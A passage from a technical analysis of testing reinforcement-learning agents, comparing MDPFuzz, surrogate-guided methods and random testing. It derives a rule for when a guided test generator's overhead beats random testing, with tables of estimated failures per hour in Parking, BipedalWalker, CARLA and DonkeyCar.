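MDPFuzz finds so many crashes in 12 hours mainly because it can run so many tests. It ran about 359,000 in BipedalWalker, roughly 7,000 times the 50 that Xu and colleagues allowed. At the hit rates that Kang and colleagues measured, MDPFuzz would have found an average of 0.7 crashes in 50 tests in MountainCar, 1.7 in BipedalWalker and 7.6 in CARLA. The MountainCar figure is close to the 0.5 and 0.7 that the two versions of MDPFuzz found in Parking, where failures are about as rare.

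MDPFuzz also needs a stock of starting points before it can search. In the replication study, Mazouni and colleagues used the first 1,000 of 5,000 tests to build this stock by random sampling. MDPFuzz runs each start twice to measure its sensitivity, so 50 runs cover only 25 starts. With so few runs, it differs little from random testing, and in Parking it found about as many failures as random testing did.

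The two studies also count different things. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as distinct if they differ in the starting point or the agent's path, so a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions counts twice. Xu and colleagues compare failures with a training log, which Kang and colleagues' methods don't use.

The studies have no task in common, and Kang and colleagues did not test any surrogate that learns from the training log. Neither study shows whether DreamTest or Indago would find more failures than MDPFuzz in the same number of hours.

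### When guidance is worth the time it takes

The time per test decides which method wins, and a simple rule shows how. Let $p$ be the hit rate of random testing, $q$ the hit rate of a guided method, $c$ the time for one simulator run, and $u$ the extra time the guided method spends choosing each test. Random testing finds $p/c$ failures per unit of time, and the guided method finds $q/(c+u)$. The guided method finds more if

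$$u < c\left(\frac{q}{p} - 1\right)$$

If guidance triples the hit rate, the method can spend up to twice the length of a simulator run on choosing each test.

The limits below come from applying the rule to the counts from Kang and colleagues. The extra time is the method's average time per test minus that of random testing.

| | Extra time per test | Limit | Crashes compared with random testing |
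|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz | 0.02 s | 0.08 s | more |
| BipedalWalker, quality-diversity search | 0.23 s | 0.20 s | fewer |
| CARLA, MDPFuzz | 4.5 s | 24 s | more |
| CARLA, quality-diversity search | 1.7 s | 6.6 s | more |

These figures only rearrange the published counts, so they can't test the rule, but they show that some results were close. A BipedalWalker run takes about 0.10 seconds. If it had taken 0.11, quality-diversity search would have matched random testing.

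A similar trade-off appears in studies of ordinary software. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) describes a result that random testing becomes more efficient than a given systematic method once the program exceeds a certain size. *A Review on the Process of Automated Software Testing* (2022) describes a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to a systematic method after a certain time.

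Xu and colleagues don't calculate how fast a simulator must be for random testing to match DreamTest, but their figures allow a rough estimate for Parking. Hill climbing with ten DreamTest models found 14.5 new failures in 50 runs, and the whole process took 30 to 60 minutes. Random testing found 0.5 in 50 runs, so it would need about 1,450 runs to find as many. The two methods would take equally long if each random test took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. With a faster simulator, random testing would find more failures per hour.

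This estimate is uncertain because random testing found only about five failures across all ten repetitions. The true hit rate of random testing could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%, which would put the break-even point between about 0.4 and 6 seconds.

This estimate also leaves out training time. One Parking model takes about 20 minutes to train, so training ten one after another takes about 200 minutes. With training included, the break-even point rises to about 10 seconds per run if the tester uses the models for only one set of 50 tests, but it is only 2 to 3 seconds if the tester reuses them for ten sets.

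Ranking is far faster than hill climbing, because scoring 3,000 layouts takes only about 30 seconds. In Parking, it found 6.6 new failures, fewer than half as many as hill climbing. The table shows estimates of how many failures each method would find in 12 hours after training, if its hit rate stayed the same and hill climbing took 45 minutes to choose 50 tests. The estimates exclude the time needed to generate random layouts.

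| Length of one simulator run | Random testing | Ranking | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 4,320 | about 8,100 | about 230 |
| 2 s | 216 | about 2,200 | about 220 |
| 20 s | 22 | about 280 | about 170 |
| 60 s | 7 | about 94 | about 110 |

Hill climbing found the most failures per run in Parking, but on these assumptions it finds the most per hour only if a run takes longer than about 44 seconds. The estimates for hill climbing may be too high, because it starts from recorded failures and the Parking log has only 132. Ranking draws a new pool each time, so its hit rate is less likely to fall.

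In DonkeyCar, hill climbing took 30 to 40 hours to propose and run 50 tests, because its changes to recorded tracks repeatedly made them invalid. It found 4.7 new failures on average, while ranking found 12.2 in 25 to 30 minutes. If random testing found 0.7 failures in 50 runs, the highest average in the surrogate-free group, it would need about 340 runs to match hill climbing. At 30 seconds per run, that would take less than three hours.

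The time limit also depends on how rare failures are. Suppose an agent fails in one random test in 10,000, and a guided method raises this to one in 100. The method can then spend up to 99 times the length of a run generating each test and still match random testing. If a run takes 0.1 seconds, that is about 10 seconds per test. Random testing is hardest to beat when failures are common, and most of the agents in these two comparisons failed in more than 1% of random tests. But a very reliable agent leaves fewer relevant failures to learn from, so a method that reaches a 29% hit rate in Parking might do much worse on such an agent.

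For tests on a physical robot, $c$ and $u$ can stand for money instead of time. A run may require equipment and a person to supervise it, while the search requires only a computer. Even DonkeyCar's slow hill climbing could be worthwhile if each real drive cost enough.
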